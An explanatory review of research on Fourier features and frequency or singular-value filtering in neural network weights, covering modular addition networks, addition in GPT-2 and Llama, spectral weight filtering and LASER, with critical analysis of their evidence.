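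With a prime modulus such as 7 or 113, multiplying by a suitable number turns any frequency into any other. McCracken and colleagues use this to convert every hidden unit's wave to frequency 1, after which units from differently designed networks look alike. Modular addition doesn't depend on the usual order of the numbers from 0 to 112, so whether a frequency counts as "high" depends on how the numbers are labeled.

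A low-pass filter would therefore remove many of the key frequencies from some networks and few from others that work equally well. If it kept frequencies 1 to 28, the main network of Nanda and colleagues would lose four of its five key frequencies. One of their other networks uses 2, 9, 19 and 31 and would lose only 31. Another uses 40, 44 and 53 and would lose all three. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with.

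Ranking frequencies by strength avoids the problem, because a wave keeps its strength when its frequency changes. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranked frequencies this way in networks trained under different learning rules to add modulo 31. It measured strength using only the first-layer weights, then kept or removed the strongest frequencies and compared the results with keeping or removing random ones. The networks depended on their strongest frequencies, though those trained under one of the rules depended on more of them.

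### The clock and the pizza

Networks with the same kind of waves in their embedding tables may still calculate differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, which can weight one number more than the other depending on the input. The second had constant attention, which always weights both equally. Both learned to place the numbers on circles.

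Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention adds angles as described above, which they call the clock algorithm. This requires multiplying values that depend on a by values that depend on b, and constant attention can't do that. The other network instead takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and the line from the centre through it depends only on a + b. The network then works out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in, hence the name pizza. Its score for a candidate c is

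|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock's score is the same except that it lacks the first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. When a and b lie opposite each other, this distance is zero and the method that uses it fails. On a twelve-hour clock face, for example, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

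To test this, Zhong and colleagues edited the weights, replacing the embedding table with a version that contained only some of the circles. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the clock network reached 100% with three. On a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The researchers also measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

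Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded trained networks of both kinds from Zhong and colleagues, grouped the hidden units by frequency and examined the inputs to each group. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints would. A clock would put the points on a circle. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

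The two groups looked at different stages of the calculation, so their findings may be easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Networks that receive the same kind of disc can still produce different final scores, as these two do. The measure of distance may also be less informative than it seemed. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* score between 0.976 and 0.990 on it, which would make them more clock-like than the original clock. But they have separate weights for the two numbers, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a doughnut shape (a torus) rather than a clock in networks with separate inputs.

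If they are right, the explanation of how the network combines a and b needs revising. The results of ablating the key frequencies would still hold, because they don't depend on how the network computes cos(w(a + b)). Researchers disagree about this network even though it has only one layer, they have all its weights, and they fully understand the task.

### Ordinary addition in a language model

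The renaming trick fails for ordinary addition because there is no wrap-around. Doubling every number modulo 7 would turn 3 + 3 = 6 into 6 + 6 = 5, which is true modulo 7 but false in ordinary arithmetic. In ordinary addition, the size of a number matters, and so does the difference between slow and fast waves.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model with about 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

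The model's scores for the possible answers, from 0 to 520, can be split into waves. A few fast waves stand out, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with some very slow ones. For 15 + 93, a wave of period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers, and a wave of period 10 raises those of 98, 108, 118 and so on. The slow waves raise the scores of numbers near 108, so when all the waves are added together, 108 scores highest.

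To add accurately, the network needs both fast waves, which supply the last digit of the sum, and slow waves, which supply its rough size. Suppose that every wave has a height of 1 and a peak at 108. A wave of period 520 gives 107 a score only 0.00007 below that of 108, so a tiny error could make the network choose the wrong number. A wave of period 2 gives 107 the lowest possible score, −1. But waves of period 2, 5 and 10 all give 98 and 118 the same score as 108, and only the slow waves score them lower.

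### Filtering out slow or fast waves

Zhou and colleagues tested this division of labour with low-pass and high-pass filters. They counted waves with a period of up to about 10 as high-frequency and slower waves as low-frequency. Each layer of the model consists of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module (MLP), which processes each token separately. The filter replaced a module's output with the nearest vector that contributed nothing to the scores at the unwanted frequencies. They applied it to all the attention modules, all the MLPs, or both.

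| Filtered outputs | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

The MLP modules contribute most to approximating the size of the sum. Without their low frequencies, the model tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. The attention modules matter more for the last digit. Without their high frequencies, the model's errors were smaller than 6.

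Zhou and colleagues describe the two mildest filters as having no impact on performance, which is slightly too strong. Removing high frequencies from the MLP modules raised the share of wrong answers from 0.26% to 1.9% and the loss from 0.007 to 0.121. The same removal did more damage when the high frequencies were already gone from the attention modules, lowering accuracy from 78.4% to 27.1%. The MLP modules apparently provide a partial backup for the last digit, which is easy to miss when filtering only one kind of module at a time.

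Zhou and colleagues filtered activations, not weights. They changed what each module added to the residual stream while the model was answering a question, and the waves they filtered ran over the possible answers. Applying a low-pass filter along the rows and columns of a module's weight matrices would be a different operation, because most of these rows and columns have no natural order.

The embedding table is an exception, because its rows for the numbers 0 to 520 can be arranged in numerical order. Zhou and colleagues found waves in the weights themselves there, again with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To see how much these waves matter, they trained the same model on addition alone, starting from random weights. It learned no strong fast waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. It approximated the sum without working out the last digit separately.

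A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 54.0% when trained this way. It reached 100% in all five attempts when given the embedding table from the version trained on text and random starting weights everywhere else. The table contains more than its fast waves, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. But smoothing such a table on the assumption that its high frequencies are noise would be risky.

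### Waves that a model may not use

A strong wave in an embedding table isn't necessarily useful. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in older tables of word embeddings. Even counts of how often each number occurs in the training text show the same periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

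Researchers trained several kinds of model with about 300 million weights on the same text, then tested whether a simple classifier could use a number's embedding to tell whether the number was even and what its last digit was. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 96 for even or odd and 85 for the last digit with a transformer's embeddings. It did no better than guessing with the embeddings of an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, although the wave with period 10 was stronger in those embeddings than in the transformer's.

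A wave of period 10 only requires that the average embedding differs between some last digits. If the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit vary far more than these averages do, the groups overlap and a classifier can't separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a wave can be arbitrarily strong while classification remains near chance. In another experiment, they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appears overall. The waves remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

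They therefore consider it unreliable to infer from a spectrum alone that a model has learned modular arithmetic, and mention Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues as examples. The criticism applies to the pictures of waves in the embedding tables, but less to the ablations, which tested whether the networks needed the waves to get the right answer.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same waves in three larger models with no extra training on addition. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers described each model's activations for a number a with nine values: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first value gives a straight line and the cosines and sines give circles, which together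 form a helix, like a coiled spring.

To check whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the helix values for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the full original activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of values. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the order of the numbers is essential here, unlike in modular addition.

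In GPT-J, a small number of attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention module) bring the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLP modules in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fixed all but about 1% of the hidden units at their average activation, the model still completed 80% of the sums.

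Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the two helices with the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they could not isolate this central step. The helix is also a less complete description for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, where a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of values worked better.

Llama appears to use its decimal waves even in tasks that have their own cycle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes, which are simple detectors for particular features, to find the waves in Llama's activations during addition. When Llama reasoned about cyclic concepts, the same probes found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and changing the activations along these circles steered Llama's answers. The steering is stronger evidence than the presence of the circles, because the probes had never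 been trained on those tasks.

Most of these experiments use sums short enough for each number to be a single token. Longer sums also require carrying from one digit to the next. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Wen and colleagues on a model whose mistakes in ten-digit additions tend to be off by one. They attribute these mistakes to noise in the model's internal carry signal, which sometimes pushes the signal across the boundary between two digits.

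## A Fourier filter applied to the weight matrices of language models

In the addition experiments, the waves ran over numbers, which have a natural order, and the filters changed scores or activations. In *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models through Spectral Modulation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2024) filtered the weight matrices, treating each one as if it were a photograph. Noise in signals often sits in the high frequencies, and they suggest that training may leave similar noise in a model's weights. If so, weakening the high frequencies should improve a finished language model without further training.

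The reported gains from the filter average 8 to 10 percentage points over ten tasks. This is the most direct evidence for the idea that the high-frequency part of a language model's weights is noise. However, the details of the filter and the tasks suggest that the gains may have little to do with frequency.

### How the filter works

A two-dimensional Fourier transform turns a matrix into a sum of waves that run across the table. Each wave completes u cycles from top to bottom and v cycles from left to right. For a matrix W with M rows and N columns, the strength of a wave is

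F(u, v) = 1/√(MN) × Σ W(m, n) e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

where the sum runs over every row m and column n. The exponential is a compact way of writing a cosine and a sine together. Both u and v can be negative, which distinguishes waves that slope in opposite directions.

The filter has two settings. A protection threshold α decides which waves count as low-frequency, and a reduction factor ρ decides how much of the others to keep:

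new F(u, v) = F(u, v) if |u| ≤ α and |v| ≤ α, and ρ × F(u, v) otherwise

Setting ρ = 1 changes nothing, and setting ρ = 0 removes all but the protected waves. The inverse transform then turns the wave strengths back into weights, and the model runs as fast as before.

Sun and colleagues first filtered one matrix at a time. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to label true or false, accuracy rose when they weakened the high frequencies of the MLP output matrix in layer 30, and rose more when they weakened them further. Filtering one of the attention matrices in that layer always lowered accuracy. Filtering the same MLP output matrix also hurt performance on a reasoning task.

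For the main experiment, they chose the input and output matrices of the MLP modules in the seven layers before the last. They fixed α at 64 and searched for a separate ρ for each of the 14 matrices. They repeated this search for every model and task, using 20% of the task's data and an optimisation method that chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. After 150 trials, they tested the best settings on the other 80%. For the chat model Vicuna-7B on FEVER, the search took 23 hours on one graphics card.

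The best settings vary widely from task to task. The MLP input matrix in layer 30 of Vicuna kept 96% of its high-frequency strength for the reasoning task but only 6% for guessing people's professions from short biographies. If the high frequencies held general-purpose noise, similar settings should work for every task.

### The scores

The table shows accuracy before and after filtering on six of the ten tasks, and the average over all ten.

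| Task | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (complete a factual statement) | 14.16 → 27.59 | 34.91 → 37.53 | 40.47 → 46.78 |
| WikidataQA (complete a factual statement) | 51.94 → 66.44 | 59.91 → 63.06 | 62.31 → 64.59 |
| FEVER (is a claim true or false?) | 50.28 → 59.63 | 53.33 → 71.68 | 65.90 → 70.26 |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer true or false?) | 54.87 → 55.95 | 44.56 → 56.12 | 44.92 → 55.93 |
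| RACE (is an answer about a text right or wrong?) | 44.66 → 73.50 | 57.75 → 76.59 | 52.91 → 72.03 |
| Epistemic Reasoning (does one sentence follow from another?) | 37.13 → 46.38 | 50.25 → 62.88 | 40.06 → 62.50 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 50.47 → 60.59 | 60.86 → 68.85 | 61.67 → 69.67 |

Seven of the ten tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Before filtering, GPT-J scored below 55% on six of these seven. A model that starts near chance can gain a lot of accuracy by giving the more common answer more often.

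The clearest case is RACE, a reading test with four possible answers to each question. Sun and colleagues split each question into four, each asking whether one of the answers was right or wrong. Three of the four answers are wrong, so a model that always responded "wrong" would score 75%. The filtered models scored between 72% and 77%, so their gains of 19 to 29 points may reflect a shift towards responding "wrong" rather than better reading.

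The same may have happened on Epistemic Reasoning. The unfiltered GPT-J's score (37.13) and the filtered Vicuna's (62.88) add up to 100, apart from rounding, as they would if GPT-J always gave one of the two labels and Vicuna always gave the other. On TruthfulQA, the three filtered models scored within 0.2 points of each other, although two of them had started ten points below the third. Sun and colleagues don't report how often each model gave each answer on these tasks, so this explanation remains an inference.

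These three tasks and FEVER account for about 77% of Vicuna's total gain. Vicuna gained an average of 3.1 points on the other six tasks.

CounterFact and WikidataQA are better evidence that filtering can help, because their answers are open-ended and giving the same answer to every question would not score well. Filtering nearly doubled GPT-J's score on CounterFact. The comparison still gives the filtered model an advantage, because the search fitted 14 numbers to labelled examples from the same task, while the unfiltered model was not fitted to them.

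Sun and colleagues also ran a simpler test that avoids this problem, setting ρ to 0.95 for all 14 matrices in Vicuna on every task. The average rose from 60.86 to 62.25. Most of this smaller gain came from FEVER, RACE and classifying film reviews as positive or negative, all tasks with two possible answers.

### How much of a matrix the filter protects

An MLP matrix in Vicuna-7B has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, about 45 million, and the transform produces the same number of wave strengths. With a threshold of 64, u and v each run from −64 to 64, so the filter protects 129 × 129 = 16,641 strengths, or about 0.04% of the total. The shortest protected waves complete a cycle every 64 positions along the 4,096-entry side and every 172 along the 11,008-entry side. Any wave with a shorter cycle along either side counts as high-frequency.

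A simpler formula for the filter leaves out the waves. If L is the matrix rebuilt from the protected waves alone, then

new W = ρW + (1 − ρ)L

The first term shrinks the whole matrix, and the second restores what the protected waves lost. If the matrix were a photograph, L would be a blurred but recognisable copy. The hidden units of an MLP have no natural order, so there is no obvious reason why slow waves should be stronger than fast ones in its matrices. Sun and colleagues report that the spectra of both MLP matrices are spread evenly from low to high frequencies, and they illustrate this with one layer of Vicuna.

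If all 14 matrices have flat spectra like this, L contains only 0.04% of a matrix's energy, which is the sum of its squared entries. Size is the square root of energy, so L is about 2% of the size of W. With ρ = 0.95, the filtered matrix would differ from 0.95 × W by about a thousandth of the size of W. The filter would therefore do almost the same thing as multiplying every weight by ρ.

Sun and colleagues don't draw this inference from the flat spectrum, but it fits what they found when they varied the threshold on FEVER with ρ fixed at 0.1. In most of the layers where filtering helped, the gains grew as they lowered the threshold from 1,024 to 64, then levelled off down to 16, the lowest threshold they tried. A threshold of 1,024 protects about 9% of the strengths in a matrix of Vicuna's size, and a threshold of 16 protects 0.002%. Going from 64 to 16 exposes 93% of the protected waves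 to the filter, which should have done damage if the model depended on the slowest waves, but should hardly matter if the filter mainly shrinks the matrix.

Shrinking a matrix could well affect a model's answers. Halving an MLP module's output matrix, for example, halves what the module adds to the residual stream. The search for 14 reduction factors would then amount to choosing how much each of seven late layers contributes to a particular task. When a model is almost undecided between "true" and "false", a small change in these contributions may be enough to flip many answers.

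Two control experiments could show whether frequency matters:

- Put the hidden units in a random order, apply the filter, and then restore the original order. If the gains stayed the same, the frequencies could not be the cause.
- Multiply each of the 14 matrices by a single factor, and choose the factors with the same search on the same data. If this produced the same gains, the Fourier transform would be unnecessary.

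Sun and colleagues report neither. They compare their method with the unfiltered models and with LASER, which removes small singular values, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of shrinking.

### Removing the low frequencies instead

Sun and colleagues also built a version of Vicuna with the opposite filter, which kept the high frequencies and filtered out the low ones. The two sample answers they print from it are fluent. Given a sentence to complete about where a company has its headquarters, this version continued with "the same building", as did the unfiltered model. The model with weakened high frequencies correctly gave Stockholm.

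If the low frequencies are a tiny part of each matrix, removing them would leave nearly everything in place, which would easily explain the fluent answers. Those answers would be hard to explain if the high frequencies were mostly noise.

Sun and colleagues counted the parts of speech in 200 answers. The model with weakened high frequencies used 561 nouns, the one with the opposite filter 514, and the unfiltered one 493. The verb counts followed the same order (219, 184 and 148). Sun and colleagues conclude that the low frequencies produce more informative answers and that the high ones interfere with them. If so, the unfiltered model, which has both at full strength, should fall between the other two. Instead, it used the fewest nouns and verbs, so both filters increased the counts.

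One result doesn't fit the flat-spectrum explanation. For each of 1,000 claims from FEVER, Sun and colleagues listed the three most likely next tokens. With the unfiltered model, "true" and "false" were almost always among them. With the opposite filter, "false" appeared for only 70 claims, and "true" was not among the ten most frequent tokens. Removing 0.04% of an evenly spread signal should not have such a large effect. Perhaps the slowest waves matter disproportionately, or perhaps this filter altered the matrices more than the description implies. Sun and colleagues don't give its settings, so it is difficult to tell.

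They also tried the original method on three image models and three sets of photographs and sketches. Accuracy rose every time, but by no more than 0.3 points. In one model, a ResNet-50, they filtered only an attention layer at the end, so the experiment provides little evidence about convolutional filters, whose weights do have neighbours.

### Language models built from slow or fast waves

If slow waves were the essential part of a weight matrix, a network trained with only slow waves should do better than one trained with only fast ones. Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) made this comparison in *Training and Generating Neural Networks in Compressed Weight Space*, using LSTMs that predict text one character at a time. They trained a limited number of wave strengths and calculated the full weight matrices from them with a cosine transform, much as Chęciński and Wawrzyński did for image networks.

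Irie and Schmidhuber measured the loss in bits per character, where lower is better. An ordinary network with 47 million parameters scored 1.29. When each weight matrix was generated from 90% fewer frequency coefficients than it had weights, the networks scored 1.44 with high frequencies and 1.50 with low ones. With 99% fewer, they scored 1.74 and 1.77. The networks did slightly better with high frequencies than with low ones, whereas a photograph rebuilt from only the highest tenth of its frequencies would be hard to recognise.

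It is not certain which networks had the high-frequency components. Irie and Schmidhuber place the "highest" frequencies in the top-left corner of the coefficient matrix, where the usual layout puts the lowest. If their labels are reversed, low frequencies have a small advantage. Either way, the difference is only 2% to 4%, and the networks learned to predict text with both.

Irie and Schmidhuber call the choice of frequencies arbitrary, because text has no frequency of its own and the network learns its representation of each character together with the other weights. These results don't show what would happen if someone filtered an ordinary LSTM after training, because a network that trains with only one kind of wave can organise its hidden units to suit those waves, and a finished network can't. The waves also didn't save much space, since a smaller ordinary network with as many trainable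 parameters as the 90% version (4.8 million) scored 1.47.

### Giving the weights an order

Some researchers who later applied Fourier or cosine transforms to weights acknowledge that the matrices aren't smooth. In *LLaVA-FA*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compress models that process both images and text by rounding and simplifying the weights after a Fourier transform. They note that weight matrices lack strong spatial meaning and that their energy isn't concentrated in a few frequencies. Their method doesn't discard the high frequencies. They count it as an advantage that half of the strengths determine the other half, but each strength is a complex number, made of two ordinary numbers, so storing only half of them saves no space in itself.

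Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, sort the rows and columns of a weight matrix by the sum of their absolute values before applying a cosine transform. This places rows and columns with similar sums next to each other. They describe weight matrices as "typically unstructured and stochastic with high-frequency variations", which a cosine transform handles badly. After the transform they restore the original order, and the model works as before. They state that sorting concentrates energy in fewer low frequencies and makes the transform much more accurate.

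Dubovik and colleagues aimed to adapt a model to a new task by training only a small table of r × r numbers for each matrix. Two fixed tables connect this small table to the full matrix, and they compared several ways of constructing the fixed tables. For the language model RoBERTa-large, on the two largest of four datasets, cosine waves worked better than random directions but less well than directions taken from the singular value decomposition. Even with r = 16, cosine waves gave lower accuracy than singular directions with r = 8.

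This comparison used only sorted matrices, so it doesn't measure how much sorting helps. Sorting may not help much, because ordering rows by size puts large rows next to each other but doesn't align the plus and minus signs within them, and a row with irregular signs still has a lot of high-frequency content.

Another option is to make the weights smooth during training. *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning* (Runkel, Kuete Meli and colleagues, 2025) did this with an image network, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, by adding a penalty to the loss for differences between the weights of neighbouring output channels. The penalty is lower when similar channels are side by side, so their order, which is normally arbitrary, becomes meaningful.

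Without the penalty, the network classified 94.14% of the test pictures correctly, and its weights jumped irregularly from one channel to the next. Accuracy was 94.51% with a mild penalty and 91.89% with the strongest one. The strongest penalty made the network easier to compress. When Runkel and colleagues approximated its matrices by simpler ones with 70% fewer numbers, accuracy stayed at up to 91% without retraining, higher than for an ordinary network compressed with any of the pruning methods they tried. Language models might respond the same way, but this experiment didn't include them, and the smoothness came from a penalty that ordinary training doesn't use.

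### Fine-tuning updates and the 33% figure

The changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights might be smooth even if the weights themselves aren't. In *SpectralLoRA*, Singh (2026) claims that these changes are "universally dominated by low-frequency components". LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune a model while training fewer parameters. It keeps the original matrix fixed and adds a learned update, which is the product of two thin matrices. In Singh's experiments, an update with 768 × 768 entries comes from two matrices with 8 × 768 entries each.

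Singh trained such updates for two older language models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, on four tasks with 5,000 examples each, then used a cosine transform to split every update into waves. For each model and task, an average of 31% to 35% of the wave strengths held 90% of the energy. Singh describes this share as a nearly universal constant of about 33%.

The method ranks the waves by strength and keeps the strongest, whether they are fast or slow, so it doesn't specifically select low frequencies. The 33% figure describes how unequal the strengths are, and it would be the same if the strongest waves were all the fastest ones.

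The figure also needs a baseline, because the largest numbers in any random collection hold a disproportionate share of the energy. A cosine transform turns independent Gaussian numbers into other independent Gaussian numbers. Many of these are close to zero, so the baseline for pure noise is about 44%, the fraction of the largest numbers that holds 90% of the energy.

The updates aren't independent numbers, however, since each is a product of two thin matrices. Suppose that these matrices are random and have only two columns and two rows. Each entry of the product is then the sum of two products of Gaussian numbers, and such sums follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. The share of entries larger than t in absolute value is e^(−t), and the share of energy they hold is

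e^(−t) × (1 + t + t²/2)

This reaches 90% at t ≈ 1.10, where e^(−t) is 0.33. A cosine transform of the product is also a product of two random thin matrices, so the largest 33% of the wave strengths likewise hold 90% of the energy, even though the matrix favours no particular frequency.

Singh's updates combine eight patterns rather than two. If all eight were equally strong and random, the figure would lie between 33% and 44%. But if two or so of them dominate, the expected figure is about 33% without any preference for slow waves. A follow-up analysis by Singh supports this explanation, finding that the more an update's energy is concentrated in a few singular values, the more it is concentrated in a few wave strengths, with a correlation of 0.906 across layers.

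Singh also tested the models with only part of each update. With the largest 10% of the strengths, seven of the eight combinations of model and task lost between 1 and 7 points, and the eighth gained 3.3. With the largest 50%, three of the eight did better than with the full update. Singh suggests that the discarded strengths were noise from the small training sets, but two of the three gains were below half a point, and all the experiments used a single random seed. Singh discarded the smallest strengths, not those with the highest frequencies.

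The claimed tenfold saving in storage seems to be a mistake. Ten per cent of the strengths in a 768 × 768 update is about 59,000 numbers, while the two thin matrices that produce the update contain 12,288. The filtered version would therefore take almost five times as much space, even before storing the positions of the strengths it keeps. The thin matrices already describe the update efficiently because it consists of at most eight simple patterns, and that number doesn't depend on the order of the rows or columns.

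## Removing small singular values

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ranked by strength. The ranking doesn't depend on the order of the rows and columns, so it avoids the main problem with the Fourier filter. Researchers can then delete the weakest patterns. In some language models this has improved the answers to factual questions, which suggests that the weak patterns were noise, but other experiments have found that models depend on them.

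### How the decomposition works

The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two matrices, one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In each of the two, one row is a multiple of the other, so each is a single pattern. The strength of a pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. These strengths are the singular values of the original matrix.

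Larger matrices split in the same way:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The σ's are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. Each u and v is a list of numbers called a singular vector, and the entry in row i and column j of a pattern is σ × u(i) × v(j). When the matrix multiplies a set of activations, each pattern adds a multiple of its u to the output, equal to σ times the activations' component in the direction v. The v's are all at right angles to each other, and so are the u's.

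The rank of a matrix is the number of patterns with a singular value above zero. Keeping only the k strongest patterns gives the rank-k matrix whose entries differ least overall from the original ones. However, even a small change to the entries can have a large effect on the network's loss.

### What a random matrix looks like

To decide which patterns might be noise, it helps to know what pure noise would look like. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes a large matrix with n rows and m columns whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. Nearly all its singular values lie between

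s × |√n − √m| and s × (√n + √m)

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with s = 0.02, this range runs from 0 to 0.02 × 128 = 2.56. With 11,008 columns instead, it runs from 0.82 to 3.38. A singular value in a non-square matrix can therefore be too small to be random as well as too large.

Now suppose we add a single pattern of strength 5 to the square matrix, spread evenly over all the entries. Each entry changes by 5/4,096, or about 0.001, which is a sixteenth of the standard deviation. The pattern adds less than 0.4% to the sum of the squared entries, so it would be invisible in a histogram. But it raises the largest singular value to about 5.3, more than twice the upper edge of the random range.

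Weaker patterns can escape notice. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, use a theorem about patterns hidden in random matrices. In a square matrix, a pattern of strength θ produces a singular value of about

θ + s²n/θ

provided that θ is greater than s√n, which is 1.28 in the example. A pattern weaker than this leaves no outlier at all. A singular value above the edge is therefore good evidence of structure, but one below the edge isn't good evidence of noise.

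*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey by the AI safety company Conjecture, found that the individual weights of GPT-2 models look Gaussian, but the singular values of their weight matrices do not look like those of a random matrix. They decline steadily as a power law and then drop steeply at the end, which is very different from the Marchenko–Pastur curve.

### LASER

In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) removed small singular values from three trained language models without retraining them. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), keeps only the components with the largest singular values in one matrix of one layer. For each model and task, they tried the MLP matrices in every layer and kept between 1% and 90% of the rank. They chose the setting with the highest accuracy on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest.

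The table shows accuracy before and after removal for two of the models. Layers are numbered from 0, so GPT-J's last layer is 27 and Llama-2-7B's is 31.

| Task | GPT-J | Rank kept | Llama-2-7B | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 13.1 → 24.0 | 1%, layer 27 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 5%, layer 28 |
| WikidataQA | 51.8 → 65.9 | 1%, layer 27 | 59.5 → 62.0 | 1%, layer 27 |
| HotPotQA (questions with longer answers) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 10%, layer 27 | 16.5 → 17.2 | 20%, layer 27 |
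| FEVER | 50.2 → 56.2 | 1%, layer 24 | 59.3 → 64.5 | 20%, layer 30 |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 1%, layer 14 | 75.5 → 88.4 | 1%, layer 24 |
| Profession from a biography | 75.6 → 82.1 | 1%, layer 18 | 85.0 → 86.7 | 40%, layer 30 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.9 → 55.6 | 80%, layer 7 | 50.5 → 56.2 | 5%, layer 30 |
| Epistemic Reasoning | 37.1 → 38.3 | 1%, layer 26 | 44.8 → 63.4 | 1%, layer 28 |

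For a matrix of rank 4,096, keeping 1% of the rank leaves about 40 patterns. (One caption in the paper gives 4, which would be 0.1%.) The average gain was 8.2 points for GPT-J and 6.2 for Llama. The third model, the older RoBERTa, gained 3.3 points on average, usually with at least 40% of the rank kept.

Some of these gains, like those from the Fourier filter, may come from models giving the more common answer more often. Identical scores from different models suggest that they give one answer to nearly every question. RoBERTa and GPT-J both started at 37.1 on Epistemic Reasoning, where Llama gained most. On TruthfulQA, Llama's new score of 56.2 matches RoBERTa's score both before and after the removal.

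Accuracy and loss didn't always improve together. The loss on the correct answer rose in six of the 24 combinations of model and task. GPT-J's loss on the gender task rose from 3.86 to 4.20 nats, so the typical probability of the correct word fell from 2.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy still rose to 97.5% because it depends only on whether "male" or "female" gets the higher probability.

The loss on ordinary text also rose. Sharma and colleagues measured GPT-J's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on text of the kind it was trained on. Perplexity increased from 4.8 to 5.0 when they reduced the rank of an MLP input matrix, and to 4.9 for an output matrix. The larger increase is about 0.04 nats per token. That is small given that most of the matrix's rank was removed, but it means the removed part was useful for the task the model was trained to do.

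### Which layers, and why

For GPT-J on CounterFact, the effect depended strongly on the type of matrix and the layer. Removing much of the attention matrices' rank did little harm but also brought little gain. Reducing the rank of the MLP matrices hurt in the early layers and helped from about layer 20 onwards. The best layer to reduce also varied from task to task.

Sharma and colleagues also reduced several layers at once, and accuracy on CounterFact rose to 29.2%. They estimated how many patterns carry a substantial part of each matrix, and LASER kept far fewer than that, so the patterns it removed weren't negligible.

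Removing the layer sometimes worked better than leaving it intact, though not as well as keeping its strongest patterns, so part of the gain probably comes from weakening a layer that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Setting the smallest individual weights in late MLP layers to zero produced a similar improvement on CounterFact, so the benefit isn't specific to removing small singular values.

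### What the removed part contained

LASER helped most with facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training text, which Sharma and colleagues measured by counting the passages that contain both a question's subject and its answer. The model also became more consistent. Among the questions it had answered correctly before LASER, the share for which it got every paraphrase right rose by about 25 percentage points.

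To find out what the weak patterns did, they reversed the experiment and kept only those patterns in the last layer. They looked at questions that GPT-J had answered correctly only after LASER. The original model had often answered these with a common word such as "the" or "of". With only the weak patterns, it gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked about somebody's mother tongue.

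Sharma and colleagues suggest that the strong and weak patterns push the model towards different answers, and that it outputs a common word as a compromise. They describe LASER as denoising because removing the weak patterns resolves this conflict. But a tendency to name the wrong language is a learned association that is unhelpful for this question, not random noise.

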